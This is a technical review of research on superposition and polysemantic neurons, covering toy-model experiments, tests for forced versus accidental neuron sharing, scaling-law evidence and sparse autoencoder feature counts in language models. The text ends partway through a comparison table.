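Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, store n features in one vector and give the AND of each pair its own readout unit. For a million features with 20 active, their formulas require a vector of about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions, depending on how strictly one counts errors and whether the thresholds are tuned. Only the storage is in superposition, because each of the roughly 500 billion pairs has its own readout unit.

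The logarithmic factors can also be large. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but far more neurons than any layer in use has. The size of Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of active features.

These results establish what a network of a given width could compute, but none shows that training would find the weights. Hänni and colleagues come closest, proving that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable before any training. This makes their construction a more plausible starting point for a real network. It also means that being able to read "A and B" from a layer doesn't show that the network learned this feature or uses it.

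Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, who found that small networks trained on lists of ANDs use the scheme that assigns a set of neurons to each AND. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained one-layer networks on all pairs and got dense circuits instead of the sparse ones in the theory.

### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

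Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reported in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a trained network performed more computations than it had neurons, which they called compressed computation. The network had 50 hidden ReLU neurons and had to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 features. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1.

The obvious solution without sharing gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, because x is positive half the time and x² then averages 1/3. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network did better, and Braun and colleagues took this as a sign that it was computing all 100 functions with shared neurons.

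There is reason to be suspicious of any such result. Suppose only one feature is active at a time. The network's responses to the 100 features, each switched on at strength 1, form a 100 by 100 table, which ideally has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the output layer is linear and everything passes through 50 neurons, the table has rank at most 50. Its total squared error is therefore at least 50, the same as the error from ignoring 50 features, so sharing neurons cannot bring the loss below 0.0833 in this case.

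Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found where the extra gain came from. The original network had a residual connection, which added the input to the output of the hidden layer. On the way, the input passed through a random embedding in 1,000 dimensions and back. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite orthogonal, and two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, so the input came back slightly mixed. To correct for this, the hidden layer had to produce

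ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M holds the overlaps with their signs reversed. The hidden layer was therefore learning a different task from the one that Braun and colleagues had in mind, and the new task contained a linear part that 50 neurons could partly fit.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with M and then fine-tuned without it immediately returned to 0.0833, so M had not just helped training find a good solution. When they replaced M with random matrices with entries of different sizes, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 and then rose again. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions in which M was strongest.

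This is good evidence that the mixing term produced the gain, but the term doesn't fully explain the network. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone, and these beat 0.0833 but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

### Squared error drops features, higher powers share neurons

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) revisits the task without the residual connection. Heimersheim is an author on all three papers, so the dispute is largely one group correcting itself. The network again had 100 features and 50 ReLU neurons, with a linear output and no biases, and each feature was active on 2 percent of inputs.

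When trained on squared error, the network computed 50 features almost perfectly and ignored the other 50. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how uneven the errors were by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 when half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, and they measured 0.999. They then changed only the loss, raising each error to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 instead of 2. The ratio fell to between 0.028 and 0.046, so the network now handled all 100 features about equally well.

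The rank argument helps to explain this. When one feature is active at a time, a layer that spreads all 100 features over its neurons and reads them out as well as possible has a total squared error of 50, the same as a layer that ignores half of them. When several features are active, ignoring half of the 100 probably gives a lower error, since a negative feature can switch off neurons needed for a positive one.

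A loss with a higher power instead breaks the tie in favor of sharing, because ignoring a feature causes a few large errors while sharing causes many small ones. For example, one error of size 1 and 25 errors of size 0.2 have the same total squared error, but with fourth powers the single error adds 1 and the 25 small ones add only 0.04 in total.

The network trained on fourth powers learned a code in which each feature activated 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. The input weights were around 0.34 for the neurons in a feature's code and slightly negative for the rest. The output layer nearly inverted the input layer. To test whether the set of active neurons identifies a feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature caused and placed them on the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was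 then the second feature's.

The code reduces interference, but its outputs reach only about 81 percent of their correct values. Smaller outputs also leak less into the outputs of the many inactive features. Despite the shortfall, ignoring half the features gave about 28 times the trained network's loss, measured in fourth powers. Adding a constant to the outputs of the ignored features, the best alternative without sharing, still gave 26 times the loss.

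The choice of neurons for each feature mattered much less. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned code with codes they generated themselves, in which every feature had five neurons, and refitted only three numbers: the weight inside the code, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. Random codes had nearly twice the trained network's loss. When they spread the features evenly across neurons and kept the overlaps between codes small, the loss was only 12 percent above the trained network's. The shortage of neurons and the loss function make sharing worthwhile here, but many different groupings of features are about equally good. Even when sharing is necessary, then, which features end up on the same neuron may depend on the random starting weights, as it does in chance collisions.

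Judging by how uneven the errors were, the result also held in a larger network with 500 neurons and 1,000 features embedded in 500 dimensions, where the ratio was 0.06. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether this network had learned the same kind of code.

With the same architecture and training data, this network left out half its features under one loss and shared its neurons under another. Having twice as many features as neurons was therefore not enough to make it share neurons. Guo and colleagues found that networks that only store features can also drop some of them, even when all are equally important.

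Whether neurons are shared doesn't depend only on the exponent in the loss. Elhage and colleagues trained absolute-value networks with squared error, and these networks shared neurons once their features were rare enough. They had a ReLU on the output, so the rank limit did not apply. They also had a bias and features of unequal importance. Language models train on a different loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next word or word fragment, which none of these experiments used.

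## How to tell forced from accidental sharing in a trained network

In the toy networks, the experimenters chose the number of features, so they knew whether a layer had room for all of them. A researcher studying a finished network has only its weights and activations. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues ask whether these are enough to distinguish necessary from incidental polysemanticity, or whether one also needs to know what happened during training. They leave the question open, but the definitions answer part of it, because a shortage of dimensions, a chance collision and a rotation should each leave different traces.

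### What each cause predicts

The table lists those traces for a layer of m neurons that represents n features. Its entries are inferred from the definitions and the toy models, not measured, and they assume that the direction of every feature is already known.

| Cause of sharing | Overlap of directions | Total capacity used | Effect of widening the layer | Effect of a new random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
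| Too few dimensions | Unavoidable | Close to m | Sharing can end once m reaches n, unless the layer takes on more features | Similar amount of sharing; very important features stay unshared, other groupings may change |
| Chance collision | Only between features on the same neuron | Below both n and m | Shared neurons halve with each doubling of m and persist until m is of order n² | Similar amount of sharing, with new partners |
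| Rotated features | None | n, a full dimension for each feature | No systematic effect | A different rotation, so each neuron mixes features in new proportions |

Widening the layer separates the first two rows most clearly when the number of features stays fixed. Suppose a layer represents 384 features, with at most two on any neuron. With 256 neurons, at least 128 must be shared. The minimum falls to 64 with 320 neurons and to zero with 384. Accidental sharing falls much more slowly. The estimate n²/4m from the l1 model gives about 96 shared neurons at a width of 384 and 48 at 768. If a layer has more neurons than features, any remaining sharing can't come from a lack of neurons.

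Widening a layer may not reduce sharing even when a shortage of neurons causes it, because the wider layer may also represent more features. In the toy autoencoder, with features active on a tenth of inputs, dropping a feature adds about nine times as much loss as letting two features share an axis. New neurons should therefore go first to features that the layer had dropped, and the fraction of polysemantic neurons may barely change. If widening fails to reduce sharing, the shortage may be much larger than the experimenter assumed.

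Retraining with a new seed doesn't easily distinguish forced from accidental sharing, because the features that share a neuron can change between runs in both cases. In the l1 model, where sharing is accidental, 256 features form 32,640 possible pairs, so two runs with 64 shared neurons each would have at least one pair in common only about one time in eight. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found many different groupings that did about equally well in a network that had to share. Under forced sharing, the features that don't share should be the same in each run, since the capacity theory predicts that features that matter much more than the rest each get a full dimension.

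### Idle neurons next to shared ones

The most useful column is total capacity. In the l1 model with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 neurons end up with two features each. The 128 features that share a neuron have a capacity of 1/2 each, and the 128 that have their own neuron have a capacity of 1 each, for a total of 192. A layout with one feature per neuron would use the layer's full capacity of 256. The unused 64 units of capacity correspond to the 64 neurons that represent nothing.

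A layer of the same width could instead represent 384 features, with two on each of 128 neurons and one on each of the other 128. The shared features contribute 128 and the unshared ones another 128, so total capacity is 256 and no neuron is idle. A researcher couldn't tell the two layers apart by examining a single shared neuron, because in both layers it has a weight near 1 for one feature and near −1 for another. Unused capacity elsewhere in the layer indicates that the sharing is accidental.

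If each feature sits on one neuron and no neuron holds more than two, counting neurons and features gives

shared neurons = (n − m) + idle neurons

When there are at least as many features (n) as neurons (m), the shortage of neurons forces n − m of them to be shared, and each idle neuron accounts for one more shared neuron that a better placement would have avoided. Both kinds of sharing can occur in one layer. If 384 features fell at random onto the positive and negative sides of 256 neurons, about 144 neurons would be shared and 16 idle. Of the shared neurons, 128 would be forced and about 16 accidental, though no particular 16 would be the accidental ones.

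Idle capacity doesn't mean the network performs badly. The argument in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* assumes only that extra capacity never makes the loss worse, and in the l1 model extra capacity doesn't change the loss.

Idle capacity shows that the layer's width didn't force the sharing, but it doesn't prove that a collision took place. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues had twice as many neurons as features, yet some neurons responded to most features because the input to the layer was narrow. Counting idle neurons would not reveal that cause.

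Part of this test requires only a layer's activations, not knowledge of its features. Shi and colleagues state the capacity bound in terms of the rank of the matrix of feature directions, which is the number of dimensions those directions span (192 in the l1 example). If the activations never vary along some directions, no feature that varies in the data uses those directions. In a real network, activations vary at least a little in every direction, so a researcher has to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as idle. The signature also requires that features share the remaining directions.

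### Counting recoverable features

Overlapping directions don't show that a layer was short of dimensions, because features that collide by chance overlap too. Shi and colleagues therefore treat it as stronger evidence for superposition when a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions. They measure this with the packing degree, which is the size of the largest set of features that meets their two conditions for superposition, overlap and recoverability, divided by the number of dimensions, m. A feature counts as recoverable if the decoder for the whole set explains at least a chosen fraction of its variance. Directions at right angles can never give a packing degree above 1.

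Their worked example is again a pair of opposite features in one dimension, each on with probability p. A ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. If the threshold is 0.9, both features meet it when p is at most 1/11, and the packing degree is 2. A linear decoder explains at most half, so its packing degree at that threshold is 0.

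This dependence on the decoder is a serious practical problem. A bound that Shi and colleagues give for linear readouts implies that if features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the fractions of variance that a linear decoder explains can't add up to more than m, the number of dimensions. If each feature has to reach 0.9, at most 1.11m features can pass. A researcher who tests for features with linear probes (linear classifiers or regressions trained on the activations) would therefore find hardly more features than dimensions, even in a layer that holds ten times as many. Nonlinear decoders avoid this ceiling, but a sufficiently flexible one can compute things that the network never represented.

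In the l1 example with 256 neurons, the 128 paired features meet both conditions, provided the decoder has a ReLU. The packing degree is 0.5, which correctly indicates overlap without crowding. In the layer with 384 features, the 128 unshared features overlap with nothing, so they are excluded from the set. That leaves 256 features and a packing degree of exactly 1, even though a decoder can recover all 384. A plain count of recoverable features, which Shi and colleagues use instead when they discuss incidental polysemanticity, doesn't have this problem.

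In real networks the oddity probably disappears, since learned directions are hardly ever exactly at right angles and the definition accepts even the smallest overlap. But then the overlap condition excludes almost nothing, so whether a case meets the definition depends almost entirely on the count.

Shi and colleagues also define a superposition benefit, their closest measure of whether sharing helped. It is the lowest reconstruction error possible with orthogonal feature directions at the same width, minus the lowest error possible with the network's actual directions. The benefit can be positive only when there are fewer neurons than features, because otherwise an orthogonal layout can recover every feature without error. However, it measures errors in recovering features, which the network's own loss may weigh quite differently.

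### Duplicating a shared neuron

Lecomte and colleagues proposed replacing a shared neuron with two slightly perturbed copies, each with half the outgoing weights, and resuming training. The perturbation is necessary because identical copies would receive identical updates and stay identical. They offered this as a way to remove accidental sharing, but it might also serve as a test for it.

In their own l1 model, the encoder and decoder use the same weights, so each copy would get the original weights divided by √2. Features A and B would then each have a weight of about 0.71 on both copies. The penalty again favors one neuron per feature, so each feature should stay on the copy where its weight is slightly larger and disappear from the other. If A and B are never active together, neither affects the other, and the noise determines independently which copy keeps each feature. They should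 therefore end up on different copies only half of the time. Otherwise they share one copy again, and the other is left empty.

Each repetition of the procedure would halve the number of shared neurons, but slowly. The gap between the two weights grows at a relative rate of about 1.4λ, so with one percent noise, one weight needs a few multiples of 1/λ to dominate the other. That is longer than the original training took to concentrate the feature, and much longer than the "few more steps" that Lecomte and colleagues have in mind. If A and B sometimes occur together, the errors on those inputs push them toward different copies, which should make separation faster and more likely.

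The procedure is a flawed test of the cause because it adds a neuron. In a crowded layer, the extra neuron makes room for more features, so the copies may well learn different features there too, and the loss may fall whether the sharing was forced or accidental. A better version would keep the width fixed and write the copy over the least-used neuron in the layer. If the sharing was accidental, there should be an idle neuron that can be overwritten without raising the loss. If every neuron already represents something, the overwritten feature has to move to other neurons or disappear.

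Keeping the width fixed also makes comparisons between training methods informative. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* ends by calling for research that quantifies the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity, to find out how much of the sharing is avoidable. If another training method gives a network of the same size less sharing at the same loss, the extra sharing was avoidable, whatever caused it.

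The toy models suggest that the final weights only partly explain why features share a neuron. A researcher with a complete list of features and their directions can tell from the final weights whether the layer had room to spare, and so whether its width forced the sharing. The final weights don't show why these particular features share a neuron, or whether a penalty, noise or the learning rate was responsible. The starting weights would help explain the pairings, since in the l1 model the neuron with the largest starting weight for a feature usually ends up representing it. But initialization may also determine the pairings in a crowded layer, so predicting every pair from the starting weights would not show whether the sharing was necessary.

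### Neurons that only look shared

All of these tests assume that the neurons really respond to several features. The usual evidence for this is a set of inputs that strongly activate a neuron, but this evidence can be misleading.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a control on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used the 768 numbers from its final layer that summarize each sentence. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For a given neuron, they then looked at the ten sentences in one source that activated it most.

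Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs in the Quora sentences. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most all began with a date, and in the novels they described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who pooled the sources would call this neuron polysemantic, but it would look monosemantic in any one of them.

Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of 25 neurons, 82 percent of 33 random directions in the same space, and 14 percent of 29 random sets of sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

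Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the shape of the data. Sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's activation space, and the four sources occupy separate regions, which a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one small neighborhood and resemble each other, and the neighborhood differs from source to source. A neuron can show several coherent patterns for this reason without the network using it to represent any of them.

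The result applies fully only to layers like the one studied. Little singles out the neuron axes in BERT's final layer output, so there was little reason to expect neurons to look better than random directions. They might in a hidden layer with its own nonlinearity. The samples were also small enough that the study could have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. Still, a count of patterns means little without the same count for random directions, since the geometry of the data alone can produce about two or three patterns per neuron.

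Researchers can also mistake a neuron that only tracks a word form for a polysemantic one. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how common this is, using 407 ambiguous words and nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses with pairs that used different words with the same meaning. In every model, hidden-layer activations were more similar for the same-word pairs. In GPT-2 this gap shrank with depth, from 74 percent of the full range of similarity to 29 percent, so the mistake should be most common in early layers.

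In one study, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged by standard polysemanticity scores shared a word form. This isn't an overall error rate, because every input contained an ambiguous word. Correcting the scores in GPT-2 removed the polysemantic label from 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer, and from an average of 10.4 percent across layers. These are low estimates, since the correction covers only the 50 neurons most specific to each word. The correction also needs sentences with hand-labeled word senses, so nobody can yet apply it to ordinary text.

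Such a neuron could distort any of the tests above. Suppose a researcher lists "bank, the lender" and "bank, the riverside" as two features, and one neuron responds equally to both. The formula gives each a capacity of 1/2, and if the layer has idle neurons, the pair looks like a chance collision. Enough such pairs would push the number of listed features above m and suggest a shortage. The recoverability condition of Shi and colleagues is a partial safeguard, because no decoder can distinguish the two senses using that neuron alone, though it may be able to do so using other neurons in the layer.

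### The missing list of features

These tests start from a list of the features that a layer represents, and nobody has that list for a language model. The capacity test requires the direction of every feature in the layer, because a neuron that seems idle may be needed for a feature missing from the list. Computing the packing degree also requires knowing how often each feature occurs and with which others, and choosing a decoder and an accuracy. The duplication test requires knowing at least the two features that share the neuron. Widening the model or changing the seed requires retraining, which is practical for small models, and a way to recognize the same feature in two networks.

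Researchers usually estimate a network's features with a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary supplies candidates. But the experimenter sets the size of the dictionary, and the training objective can favor a dictionary of the wrong size. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data formed two clusters in 100 dimensions, and so had two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 units scored better on the combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two units, over a wide range of penalties. Counting the units in the larger dictionary would suggest ten features per dimension, but the data had only one for every 50 dimensions.

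Dictionaries can also merge several features into one unit. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* attributes both this error and the splitting of one feature over several units to the pressure to reconstruct accurately with a limited code, and finds that both can occur even in narrow dictionaries. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 percent of the dictionary units active on their ambiguous words responded to both senses. In GPT-2, the proportion was nearly the same in a dictionary four times larger, so a shortage of units is unlikely to be the reason.

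Comparing networks trained from different seeds adds another source of error, because a dictionary's units also depend on the seed used to train it. Shi and colleagues report a test by Leask and colleagues in which 94 percent of the units in one dictionary had a close match in a second that differed only in its seed. With only one dictionary per network, the other 6 percent would look like an effect of the network's initialization.

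## Whether language models hold more features than dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the evidence that they outnumber its dimensions is indirect. Most of this evidence is about the residual stream, but the polysemantic neurons that a shortage of dimensions is supposed to explain are mainly in the feed-forward layers.

### Two places where features could run out of room

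A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its residual stream holds one vector for each token. Feed-forward layers, the hidden layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, read each vector and add their output back to it.

GPT-2 XL has a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions and 48 feed-forward layers of 6,400 neurons each. Little distinguishes the residual stream's axes from other directions, so most axes would probably look polysemantic even if the model represented only 1,000 features there. The better question for the residual stream is whether feature directions have to overlap, while for a feed-forward layer it is whether features share neurons because the layer has more than 6,400 of them to represent.

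### Counting tokens

GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a vector of 1,600 numbers for each, which makes about 31 tokens per dimension. It uses these vectors to put tokens into the residual stream and, at the end, to score each token as a candidate for the next one. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the token vectors have to overlap. Other models have similar proportions, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and widths of a few thousand, according to *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

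Having more tokens than dimensions shows that features outnumber dimensions only if each token counts as a feature. Counting tokens this way is reasonable at the bottom of the network, because "the current token is *dog*" has its own direction and a strength of 0 or 1. But a model could also build the vector for *dog* from a few more general features, such as being a noun, being singular and naming an animal. Sixteen features that are either on or off have 65,536 combinations, enough to give every token in GPT-2's vocabulary a different one. A network with 1,600 dimensions that stored tokens this way would need only 16 of them.

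Tokens are also an unusually easy case for superposition. Each position holds exactly one token, so two token features are never active at the same position, as in the model of Lecomte and colleagues. In later layers, the network can discard the token's exact identity and keep only what it needs for its prediction.

The token count is even weaker evidence that language models have more features than neurons. Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL has about one neuron for every eight tokens, but no layer has to represent every token, and the whole model has about six neurons per token.

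### How many neurons look polysemantic

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL with GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variance for 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

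The other 98 percent are not all polysemantic. A neuron may score badly because it responds to several unrelated things, because it responds to one thing that is hard to describe briefly, or because GPT-4 explained it poorly. A polysemantic neuron can also score well if the explanation lists everything it responds to. The result shows how few neurons had a simple description that a model could find at the time.

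Other counts are just as hard to interpret. In 2020, Geva and colleagues reported an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT suggests that the geometry of the data alone can produce two or three, which isn't much lower.

A later paper, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most strongly activated neurons for more than one class of text. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent, while random sets would overlap by 30 percent. But both classes are about films, so a neuron that responds to film titles would be in both sets, which makes the overlap weak evidence that neurons respond to unrelated things.

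*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a study of the word-form confound, finds that in the 12-layer models it covers, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in any feed-forward layer respond very differently to two senses of the same word. In the smallest GPT-2, whose layers have 3,072 neurons, that is at most 30 per layer. Loosening the threshold roughly doubles the number. A classifier that uses only these neurons identifies the sense with more than 90 percent accuracy, while one that uses neurons without this preference does hardly better than chance. Few neurons therefore distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, but the results don't measure how many respond to unrelated words.

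Neurons with one simple meaning seem to be a minority in these models. However, none of these studies directly measured the share of polysemantic neurons, and a shortage of neurons, chance collisions or rotated features could each explain a high share equally well.

### How the loss falls with width

If the residual stream is crowded with more features than it has dimensions, widening it should lower the loss, and how fast the loss falls might show how crowded it was. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) works out this relationship in a version of the toy autoencoder with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others.

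With the same data and width, changing the optimizer's weight decay changed the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay made the network drop the rarer features. Reversing it, so that training pushed every direction toward length 1, made the network keep all the features, which then had to share dimensions.

If the network drops features, the loss depends on how frequent the dropped ones are. If the i-th most frequent feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, and α is above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 percent.

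If the network represents all features, the loss comes mainly from interference, and geometry limits how small that can be. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions. The matrix of their dot products has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to n. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all m are equal and is then n²/m. Subtracting the n products of a direction with itself and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives an average squared overlap of at least

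(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n vectors share m dimensions and n is much larger than m, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. For 50,257 tokens in 1,600 dimensions it is 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.025. Doubling the number of dimensions halves the squared overlap and roughly halves the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested three distributions of feature frequency. The loss fell as a power of the width m, with exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05. When the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m. They have a rough explanation for the faster fall but can't predict exactly where it begins.

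They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and looked at the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into one score per token. Every token had a direction of nonzero length, and the average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also measured the models' losses on four text collections and fitted

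loss = C/mᵃ + a constant

with a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Sixteen of the 18 fitted parameters are constants, which absorb differences between families and texts. From published results on another series of models, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

### What the exponent can and cannot show

Liu and colleagues measured directions only in the output head, not in the feed-forward neurons, and we can't tell from the overlaps between token vectors whether a neuron represents one feature or many. Even for the output head, an average squared overlap of 1/m is weak evidence of learned packing, because random directions have the same average. The agreement with 1/m shows mainly that the token vectors are spread out rather than bunched together.

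The loss exponent is harder to get by accident, but it also has several possible causes. Wider models usually have more layers and many more parameters. In the Chinchilla series, the number of parameters grows as about the 2.5th power of the width, so anything that makes the loss fall with total size also makes it fall with width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' processing also contributes to the loss. They suggest that designers balance width and depth so that the two contributions shrink at similar rates, which could explain the exponent but would also prevent the fit from separating them. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output head, but not that they identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

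It is also unclear why language models would represent all features, since they aren't trained with reversed weight decay. Liu and colleagues offer two guesses. The first is that the usual training loss may favor a nonzero vector even for an unimportant token, because the vector can then point away from the others. The second is that the model may have room for every token, since about m²/2 nearly orthogonal directions fit in m dimensions. For GPT-2 XL, that is 1.28 million directions, far more than its vocabulary.

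Loss can fall regularly without learned directions. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a model that predicts each token from only the previous one, using random token vectors that stay fixed during training. They derived formulas for how far its predictions fall short of the best possible ones, given the width, the vocabulary size and how steeply token frequencies fall off. The formulas closely matched experiments on two text collections.

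In the theory of Guo and colleagues, the loss falls as 1/m only above a critical width. The theory also predicts that the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features above that width, and in proportion to that number below it. In earlier toy experiments by Liu and colleagues, the loss grew in proportion to the number of active features even under strong superposition, so the two results don't obviously agree. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so this relationship can't be used as a test there.

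### Training time and gradients

Two follow-ups from 2026 extend the argument from width to training. Chen and colleagues studied how quickly the loss falls as a small network learns to imitate a fixed one. The inputs have 1,024 features of unequal frequency, and a fixed random matrix compresses them into fewer dimensions before they reach the trainable part of the network.

Without compression, the network learned the features one after another, from the most frequent to the rarest. In one setting the loss fell only as 1/t^0.09, where t is training time. With compression, the loss fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training, regardless of how frequent the features were. The random matrix mixes the features, so each update helps the network learn many of them at once. Narrower networks still ended with a higher loss, because compression limits how low it can go.

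However, the two networks differ in more than compression, since only the compressed one has a bias and a ReLU at its output. Chen and colleagues stress that the exponent near 1 appears only with those additions. The experiment also imposes superposition on the network, so it shows what might follow if language models are in superposition, not whether they are. Liu and Gore also co-wrote this study and the one by Guo and colleagues, so the three studies are not fully independent.

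Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, used gradients to measure how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input and how much the responses to different inputs overlap. They combined the two measurements into a single number, then trained language models with 152 combinations of depth and width on twelve parameter budgets between 0.3 and 50 million. For every budget of at least 10 million, the correlation between this number and the loss across depth and width combinations was 0.95 or more. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, it was slightly negative.

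Sun and colleagues call this gradient superposition, but they caution that it doesn't count features. A small value can mean that a model ignores its input. In their toy experiment, a small autoencoder trained on the most data did slightly worse than always outputting the average of the training data, which would give zero response to any change in the input. Their language models also read text one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of 256, so the number of tokens alone gives little reason to expect a shortage of dimensions.

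### Features counted by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct count. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, trained them on the feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer. The layer had 512 neurons, and the autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 units. The paper focused on a dictionary with 4,096 units and found most of them easier to interpret than the neurons. If each unit counts as a feature, the layer has eight features per neuron.

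Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March 2024. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is narrower than the feed-forward layers and so takes less compute to work with. They trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted a unit as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column subtracts the dead units.

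| Units in the dictionary | Dead units | Units still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and each dictionary explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many units had recognizable meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code, and changing the activations of some units changed the model's output accordingly. Anthropic has not published the width of the model, so the number of features per dimension is unknown.

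The number of units in use grew with the dictionary and showed no sign of levelling off. Some of this growth may reflect features in the model. Templeton and colleagues report that rarer concepts seem to get their own units only in larger dictionaries, as expected if the model represents many rare features. But the experimenters also chose the dictionary sizes, and the best number of units for a given amount of compute kept growing as compute increased. The count therefore depends on how much compute a team uses.

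The units may also not match the network's features one to one. Splitting a feature over several units makes the count too high, and merging features into one unit makes it too low. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* includes a small example with four concepts, each present 20 percent of the time, and a dictionary of three units, at most two of which can be active at once. The units nearly matched single concepts at the start of training but became mixtures, because mixtures reconstructed the data better than any three single-concept units could. Nobody knows how far the errors from splitting and merging cancel in a large dictionary.

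### Dictionaries that stay close to random

The most serious doubt is whether a good dictionary has found the network's features at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this first on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each dictionary had 3,200 units, matching the number of features.

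When some features were much rarer than others, four sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. The best found 43 percent of the true features and the other three found only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, the best design found 99.9 percent of them, while one of the others matched 3 of 3,200. A sparse autoencoder with the right number of units can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss nearly all the true features.

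Korznikov and colleagues then turned to two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each dictionary 32 times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, a standard choice, which makes 73,728 units for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. For comparison, they trained dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine of at least 0.8 between the two. On Gemma, these scored almost as well as ordinary dictionaries:

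| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts a unit's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
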